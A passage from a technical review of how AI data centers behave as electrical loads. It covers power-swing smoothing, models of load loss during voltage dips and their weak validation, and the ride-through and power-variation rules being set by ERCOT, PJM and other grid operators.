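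A condenser is more useful against weak connections. In Fan and colleagues' model, if it halved the connection's reactance, the feedback that makes power supplies oscillate would fall to a quarter. It would also reduce flicker, because the voltage would change less for the same change in power.

A grid-forming compensator combines fast power electronics with storage and holds the voltage steady much as a generator does. Bana and colleagues simulated one with supercapacitors next to an AI data center. The data center's load varied at 0.25 Hz, which set off a 5 Hz oscillation in its controls. The oscillation appeared in the power drawn from the grid, but adding the device smoothed that power. In their flicker simulation, the device brought the flicker index back within the planning limit.

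Their device smooths only variation faster than 0.01 Hz, or one cycle in 100 seconds, and leaves slower changes to generators or batteries. Smoothing slower changes would take more storage. The team sized the storage generously, to match the data center's full rating, rather than looking for the cheapest size. The results show that the controls can work in a detailed simulation, but not what a utility would pay or how a real installation would perform.

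### When a job crashes or a site disconnects

Methods that depend on software are the least reliable in a crash. Firefly's filler and the training job share one software context on each accelerator, so a fault in one can bring down the other, and the filler may stop when it is most needed. Meta's filler starts through a setting in the training software and would probably stop with the job too. Nvidia's burner is a separate circuit, but a software driver has to switch it on, so it can soften the drop in power if the servers keep running but not if they lose power. EasyRider would still spread the drop over about 30 seconds, since its battery does not depend on the servers, and a site battery could spread it over minutes.

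Choukse and colleagues propose a last-resort system that monitors the site's power draw for oscillations at dangerous frequencies. It would first slow the accelerators and, if that failed, cut circuits or disconnect parts of the site in coordination with other controls. This would end the oscillation, but cutting off too much at once would cause a sudden load loss.

Smoothing inside the racks does not help when a voltage dip makes the site switch to backup power, because the racks no longer draw power from the grid. Only storage that stays connected to the grid could absorb the surplus power. Spreading the 3,800 MW loss of July 2026 evenly over a minute would have required only 32 MWh of storage, but the batteries would have had to start charging at 3,800 MW within moments of the fault, while the local voltage was still recovering.

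## How far computer models of data centers can be trusted

Before a data center is running and can be measured, planners have to decide whether it can safely connect. They add a model of the facility to a model of the grid, simulate faults and check whether voltage and frequency stay within limits. CenterPoint Energy's *CEHE Load Interconnection Data Request Form* requires facility models for any load of 75 MW or more, and the Texas utility does not start a study until it has them.

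An overly optimistic model can leave a grid operator unaware of a potential large load loss until a real fault causes it, while an overly pessimistic one can lead the operator to turn away a site the grid could have handled. In Ireland, EirGrid uses models supplied by data centers, along with its own simulations, to cap the total data center demand its grid will accept. An error in those models could therefore affect every data center waiting to connect.

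### The composite load model

The composite load model combines motors, electronics and simpler loads such as heaters into one aggregate load. Engineers checked its structure against recorded disturbances in western North America, including the 1996 outages, but never did the same for data centers. *Large Load Modeling for Grid Impacts* (Lu, 2026) notes that the model is mainly meant to capture how motor-driven loads behave.

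The electronic part draws constant power until the voltage falls below an upper threshold V₁. Below that, it disconnects gradually, and it is completely off at a lower threshold V₂. In between, the share still connected is

(V − V₂) / (V₁ − V₂).

With thresholds of 0.7 and 0.5 pu, for example, a voltage dip to 0.6 pu disconnects half the load in the model. The load drops without delay, and a preset fraction returns as soon as the voltage recovers. If that fraction were 100%, a simulation of the July 2024 fault in Virginia would show each loss lasting less than a tenth of a second, although most of the real load stayed off for hours. According to Cheerla and Yogarathnam, NERC considers the model's results for data centers optimistic enough to conceal real reliability problems.

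### PERC1

PERC1 (Power Electronic Reconnecting and Ceasing) adds the missing delays. NERC's load modeling group released it in December 2025 (Texas RE, 2026), and NERC recommended it as a minimum in its May 2026 alert. The model is a slightly modified version of one that EPRI developed for electric vehicle chargers (Weber, 2026, *PERC1 Load Model*).

NERC's *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) describes the logic, which uses the same kind of thresholds, delays and ramp as a UPS but can apply them to only part of the load. A fraction F_c leaves the grid during a dip, and a fraction F_r of that later returns. The share of the original load that is finally connected is

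1 − F_c + F_r F_c.

If 75% of a 200 MW site leaves and 80% of that returns, demand falls to 50 MW and then recovers to 170 MW.

*Using PERC1 Model For Modeling Large Data Centers* (Kosterev, 2026) gives typical settings based on information from UPS manufacturers and data center operators. With these settings, the load disconnects from the grid when voltage falls to about 0.7 pu, stays off for 4 to 10 seconds after voltage recovers above about 0.9 pu, and then ramps back over 10 to 15 seconds.

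PERC1 does not track the number of voltage dips. With these settings and F_r at 100%, it would drop the load at the first dip in the July 2024 event and restore all of it within 25 seconds of the sixth dip, less than two minutes after the fault began. A planner could set F_r to zero to keep the load off for hours, but the model would then also keep it off after a single dip. NERC is working with manufacturers on a successor, PERC2, to represent the newer ride-through rules.

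Like the composite model, PERC1 runs in phasor simulations, which assume that all three phases behave alike and leave out anything faster than about 10 Hz. So it cannot reproduce a site losing load on only one phase, or the 14.7 Hz oscillation in Virginia.

### Electromagnetic simulation

Electromagnetic transient (EMT) simulation calculates the voltage and current waveforms on each phase and models the fast controls inside power supplies. The usual time step is 10 to 50 microseconds, so one simulated minute takes 1.2 million to 6 million steps. Planners therefore usually reserve EMT for a single site or a limited part of the grid.

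The extra detail helps only if the modeler knows how the facility's controls work. Manufacturers often supply their models as sealed software that hides the control logic. Generic models can be inspected but may not match a particular site's equipment. ERCOT and Texas A&M University developed a public EMT model but state that they have not validated it against actual hardware.

The table shows what each model can represent, based mainly on Cheerla and Yogarathnam's assessment:

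| Behavior | Composite model | PERC1 | EMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dip counting | No | No | If the logic is known |
| Delayed return | No | Yes | Yes |
| Partial power reduction during a dip | Only by disconnecting some of the load | Limited | Yes |
| Overvoltage trips | No | Not documented | If the logic is known |
| Different responses on each phase | No | No | Yes |

The "limited" entry is debatable. Cheerla and Yogarathnam describe PERC1 as drawing constant power until it disconnects, but NERC's reference also gives it a current limit. Once the load reached that limit, its power would fall in proportion to voltage. Nobody has tested this part of the model against a measured voltage dip.

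Planners can study slow power swings from AI training without modeling the logic that disconnects data centers from the grid. NERC suggests feeding a recorded or assumed power profile into an ordinary phasor simulation, which works for swings below about 5 Hz. The accuracy of the result then depends mostly on the profile.

### Two comparisons with real events

Cheerla and Yogarathnam found only two published comparisons between a standard model and a data center's measured response to a voltage dip. In both, the composite load model with default settings did not match the measured response.

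An engineer compared a typical composite model for data centers with the record from a 200 MW site in the western United States that stayed connected while its current doubled. The engineer reported that the model did not match the site's behavior.

The second, by a university team working with utility engineers, measured the mismatch. The simulated current differed from the recorded current by 112% in a deep dip, to 0.55 pu for 0.22 seconds, and by 22% in a shallow dip. The team then used machine learning to adjust 133 parameters, and also tuned the duration and impedance of the simulated fault. This reduced the errors to 9% for the deep dip and 6.6% for the shallow one.

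The improvement shows that the composite model can be tuned to resemble a data center's response to a particular dip. But the team fitted each event separately and never tested one event's settings on another. The model has so many adjustable parameters that a close match to one recording is weak evidence that it will predict the response to the next fault.

### Calibration compared with validation

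Calibration means adjusting a model until it matches a known event, and validation means testing it, without further changes, on an event that wasn't used in calibration. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also require the tester to decide beforehand how large an error is acceptable, since otherwise almost any result could count as a success.

They demonstrate the difference with an invented facility. One group of equipment carries 40% of the load and disconnects below 0.70 pu, another carries 35% and disconnects below 0.60 pu, and the rest stays connected. They calibrated a model on two dips, to 0.65 and 0.55 pu, and it matched both to within about 1%. Three new events gave very different results:

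| New event | Facility | Calibrated model |
|---|---|---|
| One dip to 0.50 pu | 75% of load leaves | Correct |
| One dip to 0.58 pu | 75% of load leaves | Only 40% leaves |
| Two dips to 0.55 pu, 1.5 seconds apart | Load stays on battery after the second dip | Load returns within seconds |

The second test failed because the calibration dips only narrowed the lower threshold to between 0.55 and 0.65 pu, and the fitting program set it to 0.55. The third failed because the model did not account for earlier dips, a flaw that fitting could not correct.

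PERC1 has a similar problem because, if the voltage falls gradually, a high threshold with a long delay can disconnect the load at the same moment as a low threshold with a short delay. Odunlami and Netto (2026), in *A Hybrid Systems Approach to Parameterizing the PERC1 Model for Data Centers*, show that using several different disturbances can distinguish these two combinations of settings. They tested their method on synthetic records, and no published study has yet fitted PERC1 to a measured data center event.

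### What the 2026 evidence review found

Cheerla and Yogarathnam searched two engineering databases in November 2026 and added reports, grid rules and presentations from other sources, for a total of 160 documents. They graded each document by the strongest evidence it offered. Recordings from the grid side ranked highest, followed by measurements inside a facility, laboratory tests, parameters from manufacturers or records of computing activity, and finally simulation alone.

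They then paired eight kinds of model with eight kinds of behavior. The model's structure made 13 of the 64 combinations impossible, and no one had studied another 18. Of the remaining 33 combinations, 25 involved no electrical measurement of the thing being modeled.

The review found no fixed model of a specific data center that had passed a test against an unseen, measured disturbance. A separate search of 70 studies of machine-learning and other data-driven load models found none either. Eight of the studies tested a model on unseen events, but the events were simulated. Three others used unseen measurements, but of individual devices such as a railway power converter.

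With two partial exceptions, researchers have tested remedies for load loss only on facility models that nobody has validated. A battery that keeps a simulated site connected may be too small for the real site if the real site disconnects after repeated voltage dips or when voltage is too high.

One person did all the grading for the review, and some grades required judgment, such as where to place a recording whose measurement point was not stated. The 25-of-33 figure depends on how the models and behaviors were divided up. The database search favored newer work, so it may have missed older laboratory tests of power supplies. The main finding depends less on these choices, because a single successful test would overturn it, whatever grade the test received. But utilities and manufacturers may have run such tests without publishing them.

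### Why the data are scarce

Equipment settings are often confidential, and nondisclosure agreements can prevent planners from sharing results from a manufacturer's model. A calibrated model also goes out of date when the owner changes how the site counts voltage dips or switches its UPS to eco mode.

Some information does not exist when planners need it. A developer may design a building before knowing who will rent it, and in some data centers the tenants own the racks and even the UPS. Cheerla and Yogarathnam also cite a developer's account that manufacturers test converters in isolation rather than as part of a whole site, and that it is unclear whether the developer or the tenant should validate the model.

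Utilities have also been slow to collect what is available. In September 2025, NERC issued a Level 2 alert, *Large Load Interconnection, Study, Commissioning, and Operations* (2025), partly to find out how prepared the industry was. Most respondents had not met the alert's recommendations, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Level 2 alert* (2026).

Felter's *Large Loads Continue to Reshape Power Grid Planning and Operations* summarizes NERC's finding that companies commonly had no direct contact with the owners of large loads, which made it hard to obtain modeling data or investigate disturbances. They also had weak modeling practices and few recordings of how large loads behave during faults. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan* (2026) adds that many had no process for coordinating protection requirements for large loads, and that many were waiting for or working with another organization, usually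 their regional grid operator. Some utilities therefore had no established way to ask for protection settings, so confidentiality is only part of the problem.

### Can data centers meet the standard for generators?

Generator owners already have to compare their models with measurements. When Australia was writing its rules for large loads, an industry submission argued that holding data center models to the same standard "may be infeasible" because measured responses are hard to obtain. A task force of CIGRE, the international association of grid engineers, instead recommends routine validation similar to that for generators, using recorded disturbances or laboratory tests that connect real equipment to a simulated grid.

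The industry is right that staged tests are harder for data centers than for generators. An owner can test a generator's controls before it enters service, but testing a data center's response to a real transmission fault would mean deliberately short-circuiting a line. NERC's 2026 alert suggests raising and lowering the voltage by 10% during commissioning, where possible. That could reveal an overvoltage trip, but a drop to 0.9 pu would not trigger a transfer to backup power set at 0.7 pu. Laboratory tests can safely reproduce a deep dip, but only for individual power supplies or UPS units.

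The generator standard is less strict than the submission might suggest. The version that FERC approved in February 2026 requires owners to compare a model with a staged test or a real disturbance. It sets no numerical tolerance, and it allows owners to test the model against the same event they used to tune it. Data centers that have been through a recorded fault could meet that requirement now. The stricter test that Cheerla and Yogarathnam propose would take longer, because a site would have to go through at least one more fault with its settings unchanged.

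### The measurements that would settle the matter

The most useful evidence for testing a model would come from disturbance recorders at the point of interconnection that capture full voltage and current waveforms on all three phases. Instruments inside the facility, synchronized with those recorders, would also have to record when each UPS switched to battery, which protective devices acted and how much computing was under way. Without these internal records, engineers could build a model that reproduces the site's power draw but simulates the wrong cause.

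Engineers would then calibrate the model on at least two voltage dips of different shapes, lock every setting and wait for another fault to test it. That fault would have to include several dips to test whether the model counts them correctly. One developer has proposed accepting errors of up to 5% in power and 5 milliseconds in timing. Instruments that take 30 readings a second could not check timing that precisely, because their readings are about 33 milliseconds apart.

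Some of this evidence may already exist, because Dominion had meters at 51 data centers before the July 2026 fault. If the meters recorded in enough detail and some owners had left their settings unchanged since an earlier fault, data from those sites could provide the first real test.

Testing sites one at a time would still not be enough for a place like Northern Virginia, where data centers that disconnect can raise the voltage at others. To check whether models can reproduce this chain of events, engineers would need synchronized recordings from many sites during the same fault.

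## What grid operators require of data centers

Grid operators are setting rules for how data centers must behave during faults without waiting for validated models. Texas has had a binding ride-through rule since August 2026, and PJM asked FERC in November to approve a similar one. Limits on power swings are at an earlier stage, although Southern Company, which owns utilities in the southeastern United States, already applies them, and ERCOT has proposed its own.

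### The parts of a ride-through rule

Grid operators' rules for data centers share three parts, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. One is a voltage envelope, which sets how deep a voltage dip a site must stay connected through and for how long. The site may disconnect if a dip is deeper or lasts longer.

A power floor sets the minimum power a site must keep drawing during a voltage dip. Many rules let power fall in proportion to voltage, so a site at 0.6 pu must draw at least 60% of its earlier power. Because power is voltage times current, a site can meet this floor by holding its current steady. A UPS that did so would stay below its limit on current, but its battery would have to supply the other 40% while the rectifier kept running, as Schneider's new firmware allows.

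A recovery deadline sets how soon a data center must restore its grid consumption after the voltage returns to normal. Most deadlines fall between half a second and three seconds. Without a deadline, a data center could run on its batteries through a voltage dip without interrupting its servers, but then stay off the grid for hours.

Some rules also set how many voltage dips in a row a site must stay connected through. This matters because most of the load lost in Virginia in July 2024 disconnected at the third dip.

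### The Texas rule

ERCOT's ride-through rule, NOGRR 282, covers data centers and cryptocurrency mines. Work on the rule began in 2023, according to ERCOT's *New Ride-through Requirements for Large Computational Facilities* (2026). ERCOT's Board adopted it on June 2, 2026. Texas's Public Utility Commission approved it unanimously on July 9, according to Webb's *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online* (2026). The rule took effect on August 1.

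The table gives the voltage steps from ERCOT's *PUCT Report* (2026), which contains the approved text. The voltages are those at the site's grid connection.

| Voltage | Minimum time connected | Power the site must keep drawing |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1.20 pu | None | None |
| 1.10–1.20 pu | 1 second | Same as before the disturbance |
| 0.90–1.10 pu | No limit | Same as before the disturbance |
| 0.80–0.90 pu | 2 seconds | In proportion to the voltage |
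| 0.50–0.80 pu | 0.5 seconds | In proportion to the voltage, with exceptions |
| 0.35–0.50 pu | 0.25 seconds | None |
| Below 0.35 pu | 0.15 seconds | None |

ERCOT requires a data center to return to 90% of its earlier consumption within two seconds of the voltage recovering to 0.9 pu, after any voltage dip the site must ride through. Cooling equipment is allowed to disconnect when the voltage is below 0.35 pu, and ERCOT then excludes it from the 90% calculation.

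The rule also allows the current during a dip to rise to at most 150% of the site's normal maximum, for no more than half a second. A site that draws constant power at full load reaches this cap when the voltage falls to 0.67 pu (1 divided by 1.5). Below that voltage, it has to reduce its power. The cap protects other customers, since a higher current pulls the local voltage down further.

The site must stay connected indefinitely while the grid frequency is between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if it is between 57.5 and 58.8 Hz or between 61.2 and 63 Hz. The Virginia load losses never pushed the frequency above 60.1 Hz, so in practice the voltage requirements are harder to meet.

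If a site fails to ride through a grid disturbance, its owner has 90 days to find the cause, another 90 to submit a plan to fix it, and 180 more to carry out the plan. The whole process can take almost a year, or longer if ERCOT agrees. In the meantime, ERCOT can order the site to disconnect if it poses an imminent risk.

### Who is exempt in Texas

The demands on a site depend on when its owner completed the required agreements:

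| Agreements completed | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| By November 14, 2025 | Nothing, if the project also met conditions on funding and studies |
| After that, up to January 1, 2028 | Return within two seconds; the power floor between 0.5 and 0.8 pu applies only if the equipment is capable of it |
| After January 1, 2028 | The power floor always applies, unless the site can return to 90% within half a second |

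Sites that were already drawing power by November 14, 2025, or had ERCOT's approval to do so, are also exempt. A site loses the exemption if its owner makes a large enough modification. The tighter rule that starts in 2028 does not apply to sites that signed earlier, so a data center that completes its agreements in 2027 can keep equipment that draws no power when voltage is at 0.7 pu, provided it resumes within two seconds.

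The exemptions could cover much of the 22,073 MW of large loads, most of them computational, whose planning studies ERCOT had approved by November 2025. ERCOT acknowledges this in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026), filed in March. The 22,073 MW total is almost seven times the 3,200 MW that ERCOT thinks its grid can safely lose at once, so the rule does more to slow the growth of the risk than to reduce it.

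ERCOT says it may ask exempt sites to curtail their power use if they cannot meet the ride-through requirements. This gives their owners a reason to upgrade despite the exemption.

### PJM's proposal

PJM filed its proposal on November 16, 2026, in response to a FERC order. Other major grid operators filed their own plans for large loads the same day (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). PJM's ride-through rules would apply to computational loads of 50 MW or more from January 16, 2027, if FERC accepts them.

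Unlike Texas, PJM would not exempt existing sites. They would have one year to comply from the effective date or the start of commercial operation, whichever is later. PJM already serves around 10 GW of such load, and all of it would have to comply by early 2028.

The technical details come from a draft that PJM (2026) published on September 1, and the filed version may differ. The draft adopts most of ERCOT's numbers, including the two-second recovery and the 150% current cap, but it is stricter in two ways. A site would have to survive any dip below 0.5 pu for 0.25 seconds, where ERCOT requires only 0.15 seconds below 0.35 pu. The power floor would also apply down to 0.5 pu from the start, with no exception for equipment that can't meet it. The draft lets utilities set stricter rules, and it gives a site only 90 days to comply if PJM finds that the site contributes to problems such as cascading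 load loss.

The amount of load the rule covers may depend on how PJM adds up a site's demand. The draft rule covers loads connected at 100 kV or more "that aggregate to" at least 50 MW. In the July 2024 event, about 60 load points lost a total of 1,500 MW, an average of 25 MW each. Most of these would probably fall under the rule if PJM counts a campus as one load, but many would not if it counts each connection separately.

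PJM has deferred limits on ramp rates and plans to develop them in the first quarter of 2027, according to *PJM LCL Ride-through Requirements* (Egan and Choi, 2026). Until then, PJM's proposal would govern how sites respond to faults, but not how fast an AI training job may change its demand.

### Where the rules disagree

The table compares six other sets of requirements with the Texas rule. It draws on Cheerla and Yogarathnam, and on Egan and Choi for MISO and Dominion. A dash means these sources list no requirement. MISO and SPP run the grid in much of the central United States.

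| Operator | Status | Power during a dip | Recovery | Repeated dips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT (Texas) | In force | In proportion to voltage down to 0.5 pu, with exceptions | 90% in 2 s | Six in 90 s, or no counting |
| MISO | Draft | In proportion to voltage; less in deep dips | 90% in 1 s | – |
| SPP | Proposed | In proportion to voltage down to 0.5 pu; UPS may take over below that | 1 s, longer on weak grids | Reclosing must not cause disconnection |
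| Dominion | In use | – | – | Six reclosing attempts of 50–70 ms |
| Ireland | In force | – | 90% in 0.5 s | – |
| Denmark | In force | May stop drawing power | 80% in 5 s, 90% in 20 s | – |
| Australia | In force | In proportion to voltage; may stop below 0.5 pu for about 0.24 s | 90% in 0.5 s after dips of up to 0.24 s | – |

The status of some entries is unsettled. ESIG's *Large Load Performance Requirements*, a worldwide list of such rules, classifies SPP's August 2025 version as final.

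Grid operators differ most on how quickly data centers must resume drawing power. ATC, a transmission company in the Midwest, wants full power back within three cycles, or a twentieth of a second, while Denmark allows 20 seconds for 90%. Fast recovery matters more on a small grid such as Ireland's. At the fastest rate recorded in load losses there, 0.26 Hz per second, the frequency would rise by 0.13 Hz in half a second and by 0.52 Hz in two seconds if nothing slowed it. Denmark's operator may be able to allow more time because its grid is connected to much larger ones.

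Even a two-second recovery may be too slow for the largest losses in Texas. In Cheng's simulations, one group of sites lost 5,957 MW at once. With 201 GW-s of stored energy, the frequency would start to climb at 0.89 Hz per second and could pass ERCOT's limit of 60.4 Hz in less than half a second. Governors and batteries would slow the rise, but the load would return too late to keep the frequency below the limit on its own. A power floor helps more in such a case because part of the load stays connected.

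If thousands of megawatts of load return while the voltage is still recovering, the extra current can pull the voltage down again, especially on a weak part of the grid. SPP, MISO and PJM's draft therefore all allow a slower return where needed.

Operators also disagree about whether a UPS may disconnect from the grid during a voltage dip. Denmark permits it, while Alberta's operator does not allow a load to block current. Southern Company has no fixed envelope. According to *Emerging Performance Requirements from a Utility Perspective* (Fuller, 2026), the utility uses each customer's proposed settings to simulate both a fault and a sudden loss of the load. This can fit the rule to the site, but it relies heavily on the facility models.

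### Testing the Texas rule on a past event

The Texas rule would have required data centers to stay connected through the July 2024 fault in Virginia. Voltage fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 pu in six dips, each lasting 42 to 66 ms. The rule requires a site to stay connected for 150 ms below 0.35 pu and for 250 ms between 0.35 and 0.50 pu, so every dip was much shorter than the required ride-through time. The data centers could have drawn no power during each dip, but would have had to return to 90% of their previous load within two seconds. The 1,260 MW of load that stayed off for hours would have violated the rule.

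The envelope also covers the February 2025 fault, which took 98 ms to clear. Dominion's own requirement covers only six dips of 50 to 70 ms, so a site could meet it and still drop out in a repeat of that fault.

The Texas rule gives less protection against a chain of transfers to backup power caused by high voltage, which PJM blames for the second drop in July 2026. Until January 1, 2028, Texas sites may disconnect if the voltage stays above 1.08 pu for five seconds or more and their equipment needs the protection. In July 2024, the voltage in Northern Virginia peaked just below that threshold, at 1.07 pu. A larger initial loss of load could push the voltage above the threshold, and the rule could then allow Texas sites to disconnect. PJM's draft does not include this temporary exemption.

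### Why repeated dips need their own clause

A rule might require sites to survive a dip to 0.3 pu for 150 ms and return to grid power within two seconds, without mentioning repeated dips. A data center that counts dips and switches to its generators at the third could pass any test with a single dip. In the July 2024 sequence of six dips in 82 seconds, it would have returned to grid power after the first two and switched to its generators at the third. Its owner could argue that the rule covers only a single disturbance.

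ERCOT closed this gap. The approved text bans schemes that disconnect a site solely because of the number of dips, if the site has to ride through each of them. Where equipment limits make such a scheme necessary, the site must still survive at least six dips in 90 seconds. That just covers the July 2024 sequence. PJM's draft has nearly the same clause. (Cheerla and Yogarathnam list ERCOT's rule as silent on repetition and give its voltage steps from an earlier draft.)

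The Texas rule allows each device inside a site one load transfer per "disturbance event" but does not specify whether a fault followed by five failed reclosing attempts counts as one event or six. If it counts as one, a UPS that switches to battery at every dip would break the rule even if it returned to grid power promptly each time.

Operators elsewhere set quite different requirements for repeated disturbances. Ontario's draft requires sites to ride through two disturbances within 30 seconds, and AEP requires them to ride through two consecutive voltage excursions. Finland's Fingrid specifies ten severe faults of 100 ms each within 90 seconds. California's grid operator proposes to add up the time a site spends at low voltage over any ten seconds, which would let the site disconnect after enough short dips. A manufacturer that sells the same UPS everywhere would have to design for the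 strictest of these requirements or offer different settings for each market.

Owners count dips partly to save their batteries, but faster recovery largely removes that need. With the older return settings that Schneider suggests for a generic model, each transfer uses about as much energy as running at full load for six seconds. Six transfers would use up to 36 seconds' worth, a large part of a battery that lasts one or two minutes. With the new firmware, six dips like those of July 2024 would use about two seconds' worth.

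### Limits on power swings

A data center that meets every ride-through rule can still disturb the grid when its power swings during AI training. Southern Company therefore limits how much a site's power may vary, to 10 MW from 0.1 to 5 Hz and 2.5 MW from 5 to 55 Hz. The company checks each 0.1 Hz band separately, according to Cheerla and Yogarathnam. The lower range covers swings between regions and between nearby generators, and the upper range covers the twisting of generator shafts.

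ERCOT's proposal, as worded in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit Discussion* (Zhang and Rose, 2026), would limit power variation between 0.1 and 55 Hz to 10 MW from peak to trough over any five seconds. Five seconds is half a cycle at 0.1 Hz, the lowest frequency covered, so it is just long enough to capture the full swing. ERCOT was still inviting comments on this wording in June 2026.

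A site can meet one of the two limits and break the other. A training job whose power jumps by 12 MW every 2.5 seconds and stays high for 80% of each cycle would break ERCOT's limit. But it would meet Southern Company's cap, because its largest frequency component, at 0.4 Hz, is only about 9 MW from peak to trough.

In the square-wave model, ERCOT's limit would allow a training job without power smoothing to use only about 15,000 H100 accelerators. A job with 100,000 would have to cut its 67 MW swing by 85%. The limit is 10 MW regardless of the site's size, so it allows a 100 MW data center to vary by 10% of its demand and a 1,000 MW one by 1%.

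ERCOT arrived at the figure by screening every substation at 100 kV or above for the effect of power swings on existing generators. ERCOT (2026) found that larger swings affected sharply more generators. The screening assumed that a generator can tolerate a continuous swing of 1% of its rating at its terminals, or 10 MW for a 1,000 MVA machine. This limit may be strict for some machines. In simulation, the larger Grand Coulee hydro unit had a safety factor of 3.8 at a swing of about 7% of its rating, though steam and gas units are usually less well damped.

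In an earlier presentation, ERCOT (2026) weighed a uniform limit against limits tailored to each location. Tailored limits would fit the physics better but might need revision whenever the grid or the load changed. A very strict uniform limit would require the fewest studies and let developers build anywhere, but some sites would have to smooth swings that would not affect nearby generators.

Even a strict limit on each site's power swings does not cap their combined swing. In April, Zhang and Rose (2026) warned in *Large Computational Load (LCL) Power Variation Limit and Monitoring Requirement* that several sites could swing together. Ten sites running one job in step could each stay within a 10 MW limit and still move demand by 100 MW. ERCOT would deal with such cases as it finds them, and it wants instruments that take more than 30 readings a second to do so.

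The wording also leaves unclear whether the limit applies to crashes. ERCOT's stated aim is to limit "persistent, repetitive" variation, but a 100 MW job that stopped at once would also change the load by more than 10 MW within five seconds. If the limit applied to crashes, the site would often need storage, because filler software can fail together with the job.

### What compliance takes

Changing settings is the cheapest step. Owners can remove dip counters, lower the voltage at which equipment transfers to backup power, and shorten the wait before it returns to the grid. Dominion's customers did some of this in 2025, and their recovery time after a fault on the same line fell from more than three hours to between 20 and 90 seconds. Even the fastest of these recoveries took at least ten times as long as the Texas rule allows.

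Updated UPS firmware can close much of the remaining gap. With Schneider's older generic settings, a unit needs ten seconds to reach 90% of its load. Updated units are fast enough to meet both the two-second deadline and the stricter terms for sites that sign after 2028. However, they recover this quickly only when the voltage stays at or above 0.15 pu, and the Texas rule also covers deeper dips, such as the 2023 drop to zero volts at two West Texas mines.

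Some sites need new equipment. Staff usually return a diesel rotary UPS to the grid by hand, which no one can do in two seconds. Many AI training sites have no UPS at all. The rule lets their power draw fall to zero in a deep voltage dip, but a crashed server cannot resume work within two seconds, so in practice the servers have to keep running. The capacitor in the earlier example of a 3 kW server supply lasts 20 ms at full load. It would have to be more than seven times as large to last 150 ms.

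The capacitors that Nvidia adds to smooth power swings come close to storing enough energy for voltage ride-through. Vera Rubin's 400 joules per accelerator could sustain a 3 kW draw for 133 ms if the capacitors were full and the power supply could use all of their energy. A voltage dip to 0.4 pu for 250 ms would require up to 750 joules per accelerator.

A whole site needs little stored energy to ride through a dip. Supplying 100 MW through a 0.25-second dip and a two-second recovery takes at most 225 MJ, or about 63 kWh. The expensive part is the batteries and electronics that can deliver 100 MW at once. A site that already plans a battery to smooth its training load could use it for both purposes if it keeps enough charge in reserve.

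Utilities can help by making fewer attempts to reclose a line after a fault. If the breakers had stopped after one attempt in July 2024, a counter set to trip after three voltage dips would not have tripped, and most of the load would probably have come back. But most faults on overhead lines are temporary, so stopping early will sometimes leave a healthy line out of service. ERCOT's rule puts the duty on the customer and does not change the utility's reclosing practice.

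Cooper (2026) writes in *Grid operators need data center ride-through rules that protect reliability* that the first data centers built to the Texas standard are about to open. Cooper runs ON.energy, which develops power infrastructure and would benefit from such rules. The sites' responses to real faults will be better evidence of whether the standard works.

### A site in New Mexico that stayed connected

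Before 2024, a large data center served by the utility PNM in New Mexico stayed on the grid through a voltage dip when many others would not have. The site draws about 200 MW and follows the Open Compute Project's published hardware designs. A nearby transmission fault took 0.4 seconds to clear, several times longer than usual. The voltage at a main switchboard fell to half its nominal value (0.50 pu) and the current doubled from 1,400 to 2,800 amperes, so the equipment there kept drawing about full power.

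If the voltage at the grid connection was the same, the Texas rule would have required the site to stay connected for half a second and draw at least half its power. The site did better than that, though no rule required it to. Its performance shows that a facility of this size can survive a deep and unusually long voltage dip with existing equipment.

The same response might have broken another part of the Texas rule, the 150% cap on current. A doubled current exceeds that cap unless the site was running well below its normal maximum. During a fault in June 2025, two cryptocurrency mines in Texas reached 150% to 160% of their pre-fault current. Sites that ride through faults by drawing more current may therefore also need new controls.

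This is one event at one site. Operators reclosed the line by hand 85 seconds later, so the event doesn't show how the site would handle a rapid series of dips. It also provides little evidence about retrofits, since a site built to another design may not have the same margin.

### What developers objected to

Developers mostly argued that the Texas rule asked for too much, too soon. The Data Center Coalition's *NOGRR Comments* (2026) opposed putting the rules in place quickly without a better engineered solution worked out between data centers and ERCOT. ERCOT answered its specific requests two weeks later:

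| Request | ERCOT's decision |
|---|---|
| Apply the voltage rule only to computing equipment, or to 70% of a site's load | Refused, but cooling may drop out below 0.35 pu |
| Shorten the lowest voltage step from 0.15 to 0.02 seconds | Refused |
| Shorten the 1.1–1.2 pu step from 2 to 0.5 seconds | Shortened to 1 second |
| Raise the current cap from 125% to 150% | Accepted |
| Let sites stop drawing power between 0.5 and 0.8 pu if they return within 0.5 seconds | Accepted |
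| Allow dip counting that is coordinated with reclosing | Allowed only beyond six dips in 90 seconds |
| Move the exemption date to June 30, 2026 | Refused |

The disputed lowest step determines whether the rule covers the worst faults. The coalition's 20 ms version would have suited existing equipment, because a server's own capacitor lasts about that long. But breakers take 33 to 50 ms to clear even a quick fault, so a site could have disconnected during any normally cleared fault that took its voltage below 0.35 pu, with no deadline for reconnecting. The coalition pointed out that such deep dips probably require a three-phase fault at or near the site. ERCOT agreed, but replied that it must prepare for such a fault under planning standards, and that several neighboring sites could disconnect at the same time.

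The coalition worried that sustained high voltage would damage equipment. ERCOT worried that sites that had stayed connected through a voltage dip would disconnect during the overvoltage that follows, increasing the loss of load. The final rule lets owners keep protective trips but requires them to set the trips as wide as the equipment allows. Fast overvoltage protection must measure at least one full cycle before it acts, so that a momentary spike does not disconnect the site.

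The discussion of cost was mainly about redesign. In February, the coalition wrote in its *NOGRR Comments* (2026) that even state-of-the-art data centers typically have backup energy for only part of their load, and that several companies would need "substantial re-designs". It suggested applying the voltage rule to about half of a site's load. ERCOT would not exempt all cooling because losing it adds to the total load lost, although ERCOT had not seen much cooling load trip in typical events. ERCOT maintains that modern power systems can meet the thresholds. The New Mexico case and the new UPS firmware support this for well-equipped sites, but not for sites without a UPS.

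The exemption date mattered because many projects were already under way. ERCOT had approved another 3,584 MW between November 2025 and March 2026 and warned that exempting thousands of megawatts more would make real-time curtailment more likely. Developers who had ordered equipment before the rule was final could fairly complain, but a later date would have shifted part of the burden to other large users, who might also face curtailment.

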